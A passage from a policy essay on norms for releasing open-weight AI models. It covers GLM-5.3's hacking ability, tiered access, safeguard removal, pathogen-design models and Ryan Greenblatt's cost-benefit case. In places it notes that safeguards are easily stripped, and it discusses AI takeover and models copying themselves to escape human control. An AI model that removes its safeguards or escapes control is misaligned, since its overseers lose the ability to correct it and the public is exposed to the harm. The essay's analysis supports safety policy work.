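In August, by contrast, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It would use the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

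Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself and that its safeguards were easy to get around. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they also report that CAISI's own assessment ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks, and they concede that the model can help defenders.

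The alarm may still have been too great. A month earlier, American and British government testers had tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. This result is reassuring about Kimi K3 but is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had specifically trained to find vulnerabilities.

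Z.ai could have left out that special training, but the model would probably still have had the ability. Programmers need to find flaws to repair them, and attackers need the same skill to exploit them. CAISI defines coding to include both software engineering and cyber tasks. Virology is easier to separate from coding, because a developer could leave much of it out of a coding model's training data and few programmers would notice.

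No developer has shown that safeguards on a published model can reliably survive modification, so a threshold rule that demands them would amount to a ban on the best open coding models. Users would lose much of what they want from open weights, and many defenders of open release would reject the rule.

Delaying release is a less burdensome precaution against hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of defenders a closed model with similar abilities, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had anything comparable. But finding a flaw doesn't repair it, and two weeks is probably too short for many organizations to update their systems. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says of defense in general that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware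 gang can.

### Releasing in tiers

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations want to replace the choice between open and closed with tiers of access. The more dangerous a model might be, the stronger the evidence its developer would need before sharing it widely. Developers could publish the weights of models that tests had shown to be safe and restrict access to the others. Z.ai's two weeks of partner access was a small example, and Thinking Machines Lab has also recommended releasing models in stages.

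Tiers fit the risks much better than a single ban. They could let researchers study a model that nobody should publish yet, and let the developer publish it later if defenses improve. But companies would have to agree on what each tier means. Özcan and colleagues complain that one company can freely publish, with hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also criticize Meta for publishing its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

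Violating a system of access tiers is harder to stigmatize than committing a single forbidden act. The public won't feel disgust at a company for choosing the wrong level of access, especially if reasonable experts would have chosen it too. Experts could manage the tiers while campaigners concentrated on companies that publish models without any assessment.

### Removed safeguards and pathogen design

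Critics could easily find many of the models that have had their safeguards removed, because the people who modify them usually advertise it. But how much the removal matters depends on the underlying model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared models of 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters with and without their safeguards on biochemical and hacking tasks, and found that the difference grew with model size. Removing a small model's safeguards may therefore make very little dangerous capability available. A rule that covered only large models would avoid condemning harmless tinkering, but it would need a size threshold.

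This rule would also put the blame on the wrong people in a case like GLM-5.2. It would not cover a company that publishes a powerful model that hardly refuses anything, because nobody needs to remove safeguards from such a model. It would cover a hobbyist who removes another model's safeguards, who is also the person least likely to care, as the maker of the popular removal tool has shown.

Models specialized for designing pathogens look like a better target, since hardly anyone would openly defend publishing one. But it is hard to decide which models belong in that category. A model that helps design harmless viruses to carry gene therapies might also help someone design dangerous ones, and its developer would truthfully describe it as medical. The Biological Weapons Convention's purpose test has the same problem.

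The ban on blinding lasers has a similar gap. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, but the ban followed the narrower American and British position and covers only weapons designed to blind permanently. A stigma on models designed to create pathogens would likewise not cover a general-purpose model that has extensive knowledge of virology because its training data included most of the internet.

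The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests a more workable line in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*. Developers should filter dangerous virology out of the training data, and anyone who builds on their models should not restore that knowledge and publish the result. Restoring it is a specific act that people could condemn without judging the whole model. But the line exists only if the original developer filtered the data, and Greenblatt thinks a determined terrorist could still train the model on what was removed. He guesses that filtering might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be.

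### Greenblatt's case against opposing release

In 2025, Greenblatt asked whether it would be bad to publish the weights of models that could help amateurs make biological weapons. Anthropic had recently said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Greenblatt answered that publishing such weights would probably kill a great many people, but that those most worried about AI should still not campaign against it.

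He estimates that such releases would kill an expected 100,000 people a year, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had the ability. Most years would be uneventful, and a rare pandemic would account for most of the deaths. COVID killed around 30 million people, and he thinks the releases would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give an expected toll of 30,000 a year, so to reach 100,000 the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, partly because nobody knows how many competent terrorists would try.

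If each death costs between $1 million and $10 million, the damage is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that publishing the weights, rather than offering hosted access, brings ordinary economic benefits that large, so he would consider the releases harmful on these grounds alone.

His argument changes when he adds the risk that far more powerful AI systems will escape human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and expects perhaps 20 percent of people to die from AI in some way. Open weights make the public more aware of what AI can do, and they let outside researchers study and modify advanced models, which may help them make later systems safer. He thinks the releases probably save more lives in these ways than they take.

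With a world population of eight billion, a 20 percent expected death rate means 1.6 billion deaths. The 100,000 deaths in one year are about one part in 16,000 of that. If a year of open releases reduced the larger danger by more than this fraction, it would save lives on balance. An increase of the same size would double the expected deaths from the releases. Greenblatt notes that open weights might help outsiders build more capable systems faster, which he considers probably bad. Nobody can measure effects this small, so anyone who accepts his estimate of the larger danger has to judge whether open weights raise or lower it.

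One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could withhold their most dangerous models and researchers would lose little. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain but replied that people did use some fairly large models and would probably use larger ones in future.

He doesn't recommend publishing such models either. He calls publishing them "a unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate third party has made the decision. He expects open weights to become clearly harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks the same is probably true once they can greatly speed up research on new biological weapons.

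Greenblatt advises campaigners to criticize companies for poor tests, broken commitments and misleading statements about danger, not for the release itself. He also rejects opposing early releases merely to set a precedent, because campaigners would be fighting popular opponents over a demand they only half believe in. The history of gas weapons suggests that precedents matter more than he thinks, since the weak declaration of 1899 helped later bans. But a demand for proper testing could set a precedent without this disadvantage. Greenblatt thinks skipping such tests is unacceptable even though he thinks the benefits of release probably outweigh the harm, so both supporters and opponents of release could make the demand sincerely.

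### Dangers discovered after release

Testing can't find every danger in a model. Özcan and colleagues warn that people may learn that a model was dangerous only after someone has misused it. Better tools may make an old model more effective, as Graphistry's results suggest, and users can teach it things its developer left out. Users may also weaken its safeguards by accident when they train it for a new job, and standard tests often miss the change.

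It would be unfair to disgrace a developer for a danger that competent testers could not have foreseen, so the stigma should depend on what the developer knew or would have known from proper testing. A developer that discovers such a danger after release should still warn the public, stop distributing the model, ask hosts to remove copies and hold back any successor likely to have the same ability. These steps would not recall the copies people already have, but they would give hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare. A developer that concealed the discovery would deserve the same condemnation as one that never tested.

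### The best candidate

The rule against publishing capable models untested has the best chance of supporting a stigma, if it requires the test results to be published. It could forbid anyone from publishing the weights of a highly capable model until independent testers have examined it with its safeguards removed and reported what they found. The report could leave out details that would help an attacker. Outsiders can notice a missing report without understanding virology, so the rule gives them something close to a bright line. It also fits Amodei's call for mandatory tests and the July letter's support for rigorous evaluation.

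Even so, a testing rule alone is too weak. Z.ai could have satisfied much of it with GLM-5.3 by testing the model, finding it dangerous and publishing it anyway. Developers should also say in advance which test results would stop them from publishing a model. A company that published despite such a result would break its promise, which the public can judge more easily than a score on a hacking test.

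Companies could promise very little. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a framework that rates a model's cyber danger as limited if it doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. As with DeepSeek's policy, the limit rises whenever someone publishes a stronger model. If each new model were allowed to be 5 percent more dangerous than the last, then after 15 releases the newest would be about twice as dangerous as the original, although no single step looked important. The limit should therefore be a fixed level of ability, and developers should have to explain publicly why they want to raise it.

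Somebody also has to decide which models are capable enough to need the full tests. Size is a rough guide, although some small models outperform larger ones. A better starting point would be to test any model that comes close to the best open models on public coding or science benchmarks. There would be disputes near the boundary, but a company that misjudged where its model fell would usually lose only the time and money spent on unnecessary tests.

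Governments or the industry would have to pay for independent testers so that small developers could comply. The testers would need access before release and enough time to do more than confirm the company's own results. Anthropic said in July that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's cooperation. It thought this possible because China also has reason to fear biological weapons. The United States itself has taken only limited steps. Its voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of advanced models left out open models, according to The Next Web.

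Other measures would make the rule easier to follow and reduce the harm from breaking it. Closed developers could give safety researchers deeper access to their models, which would remove one of the best reasons for publishing dangerous weights. Companies that make DNA to order could screen their customers and orders. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs, though not the risk from models that can help with advanced weapons research. Screening would also work against people who already have a dangerous model and don't care about stigma.
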